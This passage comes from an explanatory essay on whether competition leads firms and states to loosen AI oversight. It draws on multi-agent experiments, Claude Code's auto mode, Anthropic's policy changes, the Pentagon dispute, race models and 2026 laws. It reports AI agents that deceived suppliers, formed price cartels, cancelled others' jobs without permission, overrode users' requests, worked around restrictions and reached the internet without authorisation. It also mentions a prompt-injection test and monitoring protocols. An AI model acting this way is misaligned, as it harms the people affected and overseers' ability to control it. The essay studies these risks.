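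In the team, a project manager divided the work among eight coders, who couldn't message one another. All nine agents in each run used the same Claude model and had the same goal. The researchers ran the team and the single agent about 30 times each with each of five models. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for two weaker models.

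The same teams also built a program to recommend news articles, which had to choose between attracting readers and avoiding misinformation. This time Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A company therefore couldn't use a model's capability, or a team's results on another task, to predict how safely the team would behave.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, so they noticed fewer of its failures, and they were less likely to fix the failures they did notice. The average gap across all the models shrank from 24 points to 4 when the researchers controlled for testing, noticing failures and trying to fix them. The explanation worked less well for the news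 program.

Neither having the agents review each other's work nor giving them a group chat reliably helped. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements and name one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program. A further test, in which teams wrote consulting proposals, gave similar results for Claude Opus 4.1, the model with the clearest gap.

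This experiment tests the system as a whole, without competition or selection. Norland Pumps could have the same problem if it used one agent to find foundries, another to bargain and a third to place orders. Each could do its job well without any agent checking where the foundries got their water.

### A separate agent for each user

In real markets, agents also have different principals. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared groups in which each user had a separate agent to groups in which a single coordinator served every user, using 77 scenarios in four settings and up to five models.

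In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. A coordinator running on Claude Opus 5 achieved 64 per cent of the best possible result. Separate agents achieved 30 per cent when they could message one another and 7 per cent when they could not. Many agents did nothing. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66 per cent in groups of 4 to 10 per cent in groups of 16.

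The more aggressive agents running on GPT and Qwen models often cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without permission, about four to seven times per run, while those running on Opus 5 never did. Yet groups usually got more valuable work done in the runs where this happened, probably because an agent was at least setting priorities.

In another setting, personal assistants arranged a shared food order or trip, and one user had a specific request. The coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the separate agents did. In 65 to 77 per cent of the group runs, depending on the model, at least one agent worsened or overrode the request. In more than half of the runs with Claude models, an agent also made an unsupported claim about somebody. The researchers didn't establish that either behaviour caused the failures. A more mundane problem was that agents often placed the order before the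 message with the request had reached them. When the researchers reran the failed runs with checkout blocked until the agent had read its messages, Opus 5 groups honoured the request in 73 per cent of them, compared with 46 per cent in reruns without the block.

Separate agents can also do better than a coordinator if they have good rules. In a fully booked clinic, agents tried to get appointments for urgent patients and rebook the people they displaced. Opus 5 agents succeeded 70.5 per cent of the time. Clearer instructions, including a rule against sending urgent patients elsewhere, raised their success rate to 95.3 per cent, compared with 84.3 per cent for the coordinator.

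Paliskara and colleagues also tested the agents as a group, and most of the failures they found came from passivity and poor communication. Their remedies worked because the researchers could instruct every agent or change the system they all used, which no one could do if the agents worked for twenty competing pump makers.

### Selection from one version to the next

None of these experiments tests many rounds of selection among real firms whose owners are free to tighten oversight. El and Zou trained each model once per task, and Wei and colleagues trained each model once per reward. In the Arena, a bankrupt business disappears, but no owner copies the winner's agent or starts reading its emails. Simulated populations like Eicher's go through many generations, but they consist of abstract beliefs instead of working language models.

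Andon Labs' tests of successive Claude models come a little closer, because a real company chose which models to release. The lab had found deception and power-seeking in Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. Its *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 behaved better and earned less, though it still joined price cartels, less often than before. The lower earnings could mean that honesty is a disadvantage, but Opus 4.8 also did worse on a separate benchmark, so it may have been less capable at these tasks.

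Less than two weeks later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that the deceptive tactics had returned. Fable 5 told a supplier about a cheaper competing offer that didn't exist, and it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the lab's other business simulations. So Anthropic's models didn't become steadily more or less honest in these tests. The company sells its models for many purposes besides running shops, so vending profits probably didn't determine which versions it kept.

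A direct test would need firms that retrain or replace their agents according to profit, customers who can leave, and owners who see complaints and fines as well as earnings. Critch would expect owners to keep loosening their checks even after those checks had prevented some losses. Boudry and Friederich would expect owners to get rid of agents that cheated them or drove customers away. Both predictions can come true if the agents stay loyal to their owners but harm outsiders, so the experiment would also have to measure the effects on people who neither own an agent nor buy from one.

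## Whether firms and states loosen oversight under competition

Outside the laboratory, the owners of AI systems have rivals, and in 2025 and 2026 firms and governments made several decisions about how closely to supervise AI. Such a decision supports the premise that looser oversight wins and spreads only if competition caused it, the actor gained from it, and others followed. Even without rivals, people can drop a check because it bores them or never catches anything.

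### Users who stop approving each action

Claude Code is a program in which Anthropic's model Claude writes and runs software on a user's computer. It originally asked for permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without any approval about 20 per cent of the time, rising to over 40 per cent by 750 sessions. The sample covered only people who had signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February had run about five a day. Such heavy users may have trusted the program more from the start.

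Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (stretches of uninterrupted work), compared with 5 per cent for people who had used it about ten times. Anthropic concluded that experienced users had switched to watching the work and stepping in when something went wrong. That is plausible, but an interruption doesn't always mean that the user is in control. In 17 per cent of cases people stopped Claude because it was slow, stuck or doing too much, and someone who interrupts after Claude has deleted a file is too late to prevent the deletion.

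Companies also build their own agents on Claude. People were involved in 87 per cent of these agents' actions on the simplest tasks but 67 per cent on complex ones, where approving every step takes longer. Only 0.8 per cent of all actions appeared to be irreversible. Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic couldn't see whether a customer checked the work afterwards.

The study supports the claim that oversight takes time and that people cut back on it as they gain experience. It doesn't show that competition made them do so, because people with no rivals also get tired of clicking "yes".

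In August 2026 Anthropic made an automated check the default in Claude Code for individual and team subscribers. The check reviews each action, lets safe ones proceed and blocks those that look destructive or irreversible. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users had been approving 97 per cent of requests. In an experiment, 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous request among ordinary ones. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it, while the automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent). The testers caught only six commands that the check missed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the detection rate from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

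The testers had no projects of their own at risk, so real developers might read commands more carefully. But the testers' attention also faded quickly, and they went from refusing about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

The new default reduces human oversight, but it probably made users safer because the people it replaced were catching so little. A quarter of interactive sessions had been starting in a mode that skipped permission requests, and anyone who switched from that mode gained a safeguard. In cases like this one, abandoning a human check is not a loss of safety, though people who make the argument about competition tend to count it as one. But users become more dependent on Anthropic, because it designs the new check and can change it.

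Anthropic reports that business teams using auto mode submit about 25 per cent more code changes. But these teams chose to adopt it, so they may have been faster already, and more changes don't necessarily mean better software. OpenAI's competing product, Codex, had a similar mode by July, so the practice has spread among rivals, although it is unclear from this who copied whom.

The two companies also compete on safety. Anthropic commissioned the testing firm Trajectory Labs to try to hijack both products with instructions hidden in material that the agents read. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude in auto mode, while 5.83 per cent succeeded against OpenAI's model in its equivalent mode. Anthropic advertised the result, as Boudry and Friederich would expect, since its customers don't want a disobedient agent. The programmer Simon Willison, who worries more about hijacking than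 about accidents, called these big claims that he would love to believe.

### Engineers who review instead of writing

AI companies delegate much of their own work too. Claude was writing 80 per cent of Anthropic's code by June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. In September, it wrote over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions, according to a securities filing reported in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). Each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. In a September post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

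These figures measure delegation, which is different from loss of oversight. An editor who writes none of a newspaper's articles can still decide what the paper prints. Anthropic's engineers increasingly direct and review Claude's work, so they may still be in control if they understand what they review and can reject it.

The volume of code makes review difficult. Suppose an engineer who wrote 100 lines a day in 2024 now has to review 4,500 a day. Reading them all in eight hours would leave about six seconds per line. The engineer would have to rely on automated tests, summaries or another AI for much of the code, and would know only what those showed about it.

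A fall in human intervention is also hard to interpret. Anthropic's staff intervened 3.3 times per Claude Code session in December 2025, down from 5.4 in August. Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled over the same period, so they may have had fewer mistakes to correct. But Claude is also taking over some of the judgement. The Next Web reports that at difficult points in research sessions, Claude matched the human researcher's judgement about the next step 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026.

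Anthropic's research has sped up much less than its code output has grown. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August the company considered its research significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast. Even a 50% speed-up would matter, since a laboratory that does eighteen months' work in a year gains six months on one that doesn't. Rivals therefore have a strong reason to delegate work to AI. But Anthropic's figures cover the overall gain from using Claude and don't separate out the extra speed a company gets by reviewing Claude's work less, which is what the premise about oversight concerns.

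### The promise to pause

Anthropic named competition as a reason when it dropped a safety commitment from its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a voluntary set of rules on catastrophic risks. Since 2023 the policy had committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Many readers understood this as a promise to pause if the safeguards weren't ready. The change came in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

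Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a "collective action problem" as the reason. If one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. An Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported. According to Firstpost, the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

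This is very close to Critch's argument, and it comes from a company under the pressure he described. But Anthropic added that the situation "has not yet arisen", so it was acting on a forecast that careful developers would fall behind. Its decision shows that expecting a disadvantage can be enough to make a company loosen a commitment, even if the disadvantage later turns out to be small. The decision isn't evidence that careful developers actually fall behind.

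There were also reasons besides competition. In its announcement of the new version, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it often couldn't tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which weakened its case for action by other companies and governments. Politicians had come to favour competitiveness over safety. Some of the strictest safeguards might also be impossible for one company to build, however long it took. The research organisation RAND, for example, described its highest standard for protecting models from theft as "currently not possible".

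The same announcement gives evidence against a large overhead. Anthropic had put its existing safeguards in place on its own, at what it considered a reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic's first version, so companies sometimes copy a rival's caution as well as its shortcuts.

Anthropic replaced the old promise partly with conditional ones. If it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained or no longer believes its lead is significant. If it has strong evidence that all its leading competitors can make such an argument, it will match their precautions and delay until it has done so. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) still had an appendix of commitments related to competitors. Such promises could help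 companies that would all prefer to be careful, but they do little if no company can verify what the others are doing.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund found the change less drastic than it first looked. Anthropic hadn't lowered any existing safeguard, and the second version of the policy had already let the company relax its precautions if a competitor was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent ones. They added that a promise to pause gives a company a reason not to admit that its model has reached a threshold. They still thought that dropping the promise made the release of unacceptably risky models more likely, and they feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

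In November the Center for AI Safety organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", as The Next Web (2026) reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. Its signatories accused Anthropic of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about, and the organisers cited the February decision. On this reading, Anthropic also adds to the pressure it complains of, because its rivals can cite its pace to justify their own.

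It is unclear whether Anthropic gained. It gained time only if the old promise would have delayed a model it later released, and the escape clause makes that hard to judge. If many other companies followed Anthropic, their withdrawals would be fairly easy to spot, because Williams and Freund counted 11 others with similar frameworks. The best-documented later decisions by a direct rival are OpenAI's, and they moved in the opposite direction from Anthropic's.

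### Pauses after incidents

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company wrote that its frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. A model must also pass one review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before release. OpenAI had announced on 18 August that it would pause some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, according to *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (Axios, 2026).

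Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, usually by working around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but tightened its controls in October by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

These decisions count against a simple version of the argument, that competition can only lead a company to loosen its controls. Both companies accepted delay or inconvenience while competing directly with each other. Each responded to its own incident, so neither seems to have copied the other. A visible failure can apparently outweigh the fear of falling behind, at least for a while.

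The September pause lasted 11 days, and a company can absorb a single delay like that. Working offline will be a better test of Critch's control loop because it is a recurring burden, since models that will use the internet have to practise or take tests on imitations of it. If competition works as Critch describes, the companies will restore live access once the incidents fade from memory or a rival pulls ahead. The loop is weaker than he thought if they keep the restriction for years and remain competitive.

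The incidents were also clearly caused by a model that had accessed something it shouldn't have. Harm that builds up from thousands of permitted actions, like the drained aquifer in the pump makers' valley, might never trigger a pause.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon gave Anthropic a choice between loosening its restrictions on military use and losing business. Anthropic had been the first leading AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks. During months of negotiation, the Pentagon insisted on using Claude for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic wanted to exclude mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

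Anthropic explained its two exceptions in *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026). It thought current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and that mass surveillance violated fundamental rights. It also said that, to its knowledge, the exceptions had never affected a government mission. In a later statement, Anthropic agreed that operational decisions belonged to the military.

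On 27 February 2026, Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government had historically reserved for adversaries of the United States. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day.

OpenAI did not regard its terms as looser. Its *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three uses it would not allow: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. OpenAI kept control of its safety software, and its models would run only in the cloud, with cleared OpenAI staff involved. It argued that fully autonomous weapons would need a model running on the weapon itself. That argument is weaker for a weapon that stays connected to a data centre.

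OpenAI's contract allows the Pentagon to use the system for all lawful purposes. It bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or the Pentagon's own policy "requires human control". Anthropic's proposed exception would have applied whatever the policy was. OpenAI said its contract refers to the policies in force when it was signed, so a later change wouldn't loosen the restriction. On paper, OpenAI accepted a narrower restriction than Anthropic's, which it hoped to enforce better. Three days after the agreement, OpenAI announced stronger wording against domestic surveillance.

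OpenAI also opposed the designation and asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every company. Tom's Hardware reported that about 70 OpenAI employees had signed a letter of solidarity with Anthropic, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff the company shared Anthropic's "red lines".

Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) quotes the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, who estimated in September that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved from Anthropic to rival suppliers. Michael also said that users of Maven, Palantir's military system, liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok "way faster than both of them". Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting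 of Anthropic* (2026).

Michael is not a neutral judge of the replacements, but the shift in contracts fits the premise fairly well. The supplier that insisted on a firmer restriction lost business, and suppliers with more acceptable terms replaced it. Anthropic didn't adopt their terms, and it was still fighting the designation in October.

The cause fits Critch's control loop less well. In that loop a careful firm only loses orders, whereas here one very powerful customer objected to the restriction and used its legal powers against the supplier. The federal judge Rita Lin drew much the same distinction in March when she suspended the government's ban on Anthropic. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* quotes her as writing that the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude" if it worried about its chain of command, and that the measures seemed designed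 to punish the company. If the Pentagon had only changed supplier, that would have been ordinary market pressure and would have cost Anthropic much less.

The courts have disagreed about the punishment. In August Lin ruled that the Pentagon had acted illegally (NPR, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). Her ruling struck down one of two parallel designations, but in September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted that "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" could make military operations fail. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). A bipartisan group of 17 former officials supported the request, warning that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, 2026, *Former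 U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*). If the officials are right, other suppliers may give up restrictions before anyone asks them to.

Rivalry between states was at most a background factor. OpenAI mentioned that adversaries were increasingly using AI, and Michael worried about relying on one model that might fall behind the best ones. Neither pointed to a foreign autonomous weapon that had forced the Pentagon to act, the situation the defence official Bob Work had expected.

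### Human judgement in American weapons policy

Directive 3000.09 of January 2023, which OpenAI's contract cites, allows autonomous weapons. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and calls for rigorous testing in realistic conditions, but it doesn't require a person to approve each shot. The Pentagon could therefore delegate much more to machines without changing the rule, by interpreting "appropriate" more broadly.

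Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the push to put AI into weapons has exposed disagreement about what an autonomous weapon is. A restriction on "fully autonomous" weapons may then rule out very little, because a system with a nominal human supervisor can fall outside it.

In June 2026 President Trump told the US military and national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). The same month, Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill that would keep lethal force under human authority (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*). Faster adoption is compatible with human authority in principle, as long as the people in charge have enough time to think through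 their decisions.

The Pentagon also keeps some restrictions that slow it down. One official told Vincent that work that took 20 minutes with Claude at home took four hours on government systems, where the AI platform doesn't let staff build agents or connect it to their email. One person's estimate is weak evidence about the whole department, but these restrictions suggest that the Pentagon hasn't given up every control for speed.

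### Measuring the effect of competition

Anthropic created a natural experiment when it made auto mode the default in Claude Code for individual and team subscribers from 14 August, while large organisations still had to opt in. Suppose the output of small teams then rose by 30 per cent in two months and that of large organisations by 12 per cent. The estimated gain from the new default would be 18 percentage points, provided that output would otherwise have grown equally fast in both groups. Researchers would have to subtract the time people spent fixing mistakes and count harm to outsiders separately.

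That comparison would measure the gain but not the influence of competition. To measure that influence, researchers could compare firms in crowded markets with similar organisations that have few rivals, such as regulated monopolies. If both give up human approval at the same rate, convenience is a better explanation than competition. Researchers could also study whether firms loosen their checks soon after losing customers to a less careful rival, and how often they restore a check after an accident.

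A company could test whether its reviewers are still in control by planting serious errors in ordinary code changes, much as Anthropic did with dangerous commands in its experiment. If reviewers caught fewer of the errors as the volume of code grew, the company would be losing oversight of the work it had delegated. AI developers could also publish how many days each safety measure delayed a model and what their competitors released in the meantime.

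Military data would be harder to get. The most useful figures would be how long operators spend on each AI-recommended target and how many they reject, before and after a rival adopts a faster system. A high approval rate alone would not show that oversight had loosened, because the recommendations might be good. Armies could test whether operators are paying attention by including some targets in exercises that they should reject.

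## Whether laws and agreements can limit the pressure

Norland's founder could have kept the manager's signature if a rule had required every other pump maker to keep one too. Hendrycks and Critch both accept that this kind of coordination could stop the processes they fear. They disagree with their critics mainly about how likely such coordination is.

### The motive to survive

Carl Shulman made the optimistic case in the comments on Critch's post in 2021, arguing that few parties would have to agree. By his figures, the American economy was worth more than $20 trillion a year, or over $40 trillion with NATO allies and Japan, and China's was worth more than $14 trillion, in a world economy of over $130 trillion. The AI and computing industries were even more concentrated. Shulman argued that governments of this size could force a slowdown, since they regulate companies and invade small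 countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction. They were also far enough ahead of everyone else to keep their lead despite a large handicap.

Shulman assumed that each government would have AI advisers that didn't blatantly lie to it. They would warn a president that an uncontrolled race was likely to kill everybody, including the president, and would help officials stop any company that tried to overthrow the government. Shulman therefore thought that limiting the race was more like avoiding nuclear war than slowing climate change. Leaders have a personal stake in avoiding a nuclear war because it could kill them, whereas cutting emissions imposes an expense now and mostly benefits other countries and later generations.

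Another participant argued that if governments always took a temporary advantage, the United States and the Soviet Union would have used nuclear weapons in any war where the weapons would help, and would have destroyed each other in the 1950s. On this view, even the many near misses since then suggest that something strongly discourages governments from nuclear war, though luck may also have helped prevent one.

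Shulman didn't think agreement was certain. He wrote that the United States and China might well wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks, though he thought they probably wouldn't. Critch estimated a chance of 10 per cent or more that two or more cultures would give up control step by step until humanity died out this century. In 2024 he put the chance of a similar outcome at 50 per cent.

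*Against racing to AGI* (2025) supports Shulman's side with a different argument. People who favour racing to build artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can, often describe a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does. The paper argues that they overestimate the prize and that racing makes the opponent more likely to race too, so racing isn't in a country's own interest. If that is right, a treaty mainly has to reassure each side that the other won't race, whereas in a true prisoner's dilemma it also has to punish cheating.

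### Three ways the motive could fail

Leaders respond to threats they can see, and the loss of control might never look like a threat. Critch's example of a careless subculture inside a careful country depends on changes too subtle to make the leaders negotiate. Suppose governments would call a summit if the share of major business decisions made without human approval rose by more than 5 percentage points in a year. A rise of 4 points a year would never trigger the summit, but it would add up to 60 points after fifteen years. Shulman's honest advisers are a good answer to this problem, since they can add up the small steps. The answer is weaker when the expected harm is to a town's water supply rather than the president's life. In that case, climate change is a better comparison than nuclear war.

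Delegation may also be hard to undo once a conflict has begun. In the discussion of military AIs that make hair-trigger threats, one commenter distinguished whether leaders could take back control from whether they would want to. Events might move so fast that a general who paused the machines would give the enemy a decisive advantage. So besides keeping an off switch, governments would have to agree before a war on which decisions they would never delegate.

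Lax jurisdictions could draw business away from strict ones, as they do in version 1c of the Production Web. Christiano thought that low-tax havens would gain ground slowly. Shulman expected the leading powers to coerce a haven that endangered them, but conceded that this could change if AI let tiny firms or countries match the superpowers before anyone could stop them. Coercion also wouldn't work if the lax jurisdiction were a leading power.

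### How a race lowers safety

Shulman had earlier helped build a formal model of the problem. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of precautions s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

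A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's *enmity* towards the others. At e = 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A large µ means that skill matters a lot compared with taking risks.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. A team that lowers its precautions by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth se, so it gains εse/µ. But it would have won one time in n anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε, which it values at ε/n. The gain and the loss balance when

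s = µ/(en),

so the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en. With five teams, e = 1 and µ = 2, each team takes 40 per cent of full precautions, and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. With two teams it is zero.

The next table gives the chance of disaster under this and two other assumptions about what the teams know, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| | No team knows any skill level | Each knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
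|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams (e = 1, µ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams (e = 1, µ = 2) | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, half the enmity | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, skill twice as important | 20% | 33% | 45% |

Merging teams, building trust and choosing technologies that reward skill all reduce this risk. As an exception to the first, having more teams can be safer when each knows only its own skill and skill matters a lot, because a weak team that took risks is then unlikely to win.

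Surprisingly, information about rivals can make a race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader who knows that a rival is close has a reason to cut precautions. People seem to behave similarly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind in a simplified race leaned more towards the unsafe option. Participants also responded to their opponent's last move.

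The model doesn't show that secrecy is the best policy, because its teams can't make agreements and so have no use for the information needed to check one. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can prevent the trust an agreement needs, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that racing itself promotes secrecy, which makes public debate about the risks harder.

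A variation on the five-team example shows how a law or agreement could benefit every team by requiring precautions that would hurt any team that took them alone. When every team takes 40 per cent precautions, each has a 20 per cent chance of winning and an 8 per cent chance of winning safely, and the overall risk of disaster is 60 per cent. If one team doubles its precautions and the others change nothing, its chance of winning safely drops to about 5 per cent, and the overall risk falls only to 57 per cent. If a law makes all five teams double their precautions, the risk falls to 20 per cent, and each team's chance of winning safely rises to 16 per cent.

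### When regulating a race helps

A law can also slow a race that was worth running. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses an evolutionary game to distinguish such races from those that should be slowed. Two developers race through a fixed number of steps towards a large prize. A safe developer takes precautions that reduce its earnings and moves at speed 1. An unsafe developer moves at a higher speed s, but with probability p a setback makes it lose everything. Developers tend to copy whichever strategy earns more.

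When the prize is close and large, two safe developers share it. Two unsafe ones also share it and get it s times sooner, if they avoid a setback. Safety is therefore better for both when

p > 1 − 1/s.

But an unsafe developer that meets a safe one takes the whole prize. Safety spreads by imitation only if the risk is high enough to outweigh this temptation, which requires

p > 1 − 1/(3s).

If unsafe developers are 50 per cent faster, the two thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent. The table shows a developer's expected payoff on each side of these thresholds. The unit is the whole prize divided by the time a safe developer needs to reach it. The table omits the small earnings along the way.

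| Risk of a setback | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against safe | What spreads | Effect of enforcing safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.20 | Unsafe | Each loses 0.10 |
| 60% | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.60 | Unsafe | Each gains 0.20 |
| 90% | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.15 | Safe | Little, as developers choose safety anyway |

Regulation helps only in the middle row. The range in which it helps is wider with more than two developers, because it is more likely that at least one will cut corners.

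The advice changes if the prize is far away and developers depend mainly on what they earn at each step. Safe strategies then tend to spread without help, and when the risk is low they can spread too far. In that case, Han and colleagues recommend less monitoring so that developers take more risks.

Welfare in the model is the average payoff of the developers, and the setback falls on the unsafe developer or, in an extension, on everyone in the race, so harm to people outside the race isn't counted. If the gamble in the top row also drained a town's aquifer, the gain of 0.10 for each developer might be much smaller than the town's loss. The model gives good reason not to assume that every race needs regulation, but relying on it would lead to too little regulation wherever the harm falls on bystanders.

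### One careful laboratory or a common rule

Most 2026 rules deal with safety measures and leave the speed of development to each company. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a model in which that omission matters a great deal. Three laboratories race from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each gains from arriving first but accounts for only a third of the danger its own speed creates.

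Gan assumed that the racing laboratories finish in 18 months with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common limit chosen to maximise their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the risk would fall to 6 per cent. If only one laboratory kept to the limit, the others would slow down a little and the risk would fall to 57 per cent, which is 27 per cent of the reduction under the common limit. A voluntary pledge to observe the limit wouldn't last, because each laboratory would gain by speeding up again.

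Safety work helps less than one might expect if nothing limits how fast laboratories move. When every laboratory raises the share of its computing power used for safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the risk falls only to about 54 per cent, partly because the laboratories respond by racing faster.

The 75 per cent is an assumption from a published scenario. If the risk starts at 25 per cent instead, the common rule still cuts it to about 4 per cent. But the rule is drastic, since it limits laboratories to spending less than 1 per cent of their computing power on making AI more capable. It would also be hard to enforce, because a laboratory that secretly cheated would still improve its chance of winning.

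### The rules of 2026

None of the five main American and British initiatives of 2026 sets a substantive minimum of oversight that binds every competitor.

| Initiative | Status in early December 2026 | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Compulsory disclosure |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Compulsory disclosure |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Compulsory audits, from 2028 |
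| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Signed on 29 September 2026 | Voluntary |
| Manchester Compact | British proposal for 2027 | No binding force so far |

According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), California requires large developers of frontier AI to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's law covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million and gives them 72 hours to report an incident. A first violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million, or 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company covered, so the fine may deter developers less than the bad publicity.

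California's law requires a large developer to publish a framework and follow it. But the company writes the framework itself, and may weaken it later if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. The law can therefore stop a company from secretly breaking a promise, but the company can still openly drop one because of competition, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause.

Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Illinois is the first American state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. Audits make false claims riskier, but their accuracy matters as much as the penalties behind them, since harsh penalties combined with poor evaluation favour pretence in Lo and Zhao's model. Unless a state also sets a standard, an auditor can only check whether a company meets the standard it set for itself.

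Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord. It calls for four layers of control: model monitoring, an internal team to check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. President Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

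The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the companies have since agreed, on 3 December, to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. If those standards are strict and all six companies follow them, they could limit how far American rivals weaken their controls. But no Chinese developer signed the accord, and a company that left would face no legal penalty. Regular meetings to set standards may also raise antitrust concerns, as Gan notes, though American guidance treats joint work on standards more leniently than agreements on prices.

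### Limits on what a deployed system may do

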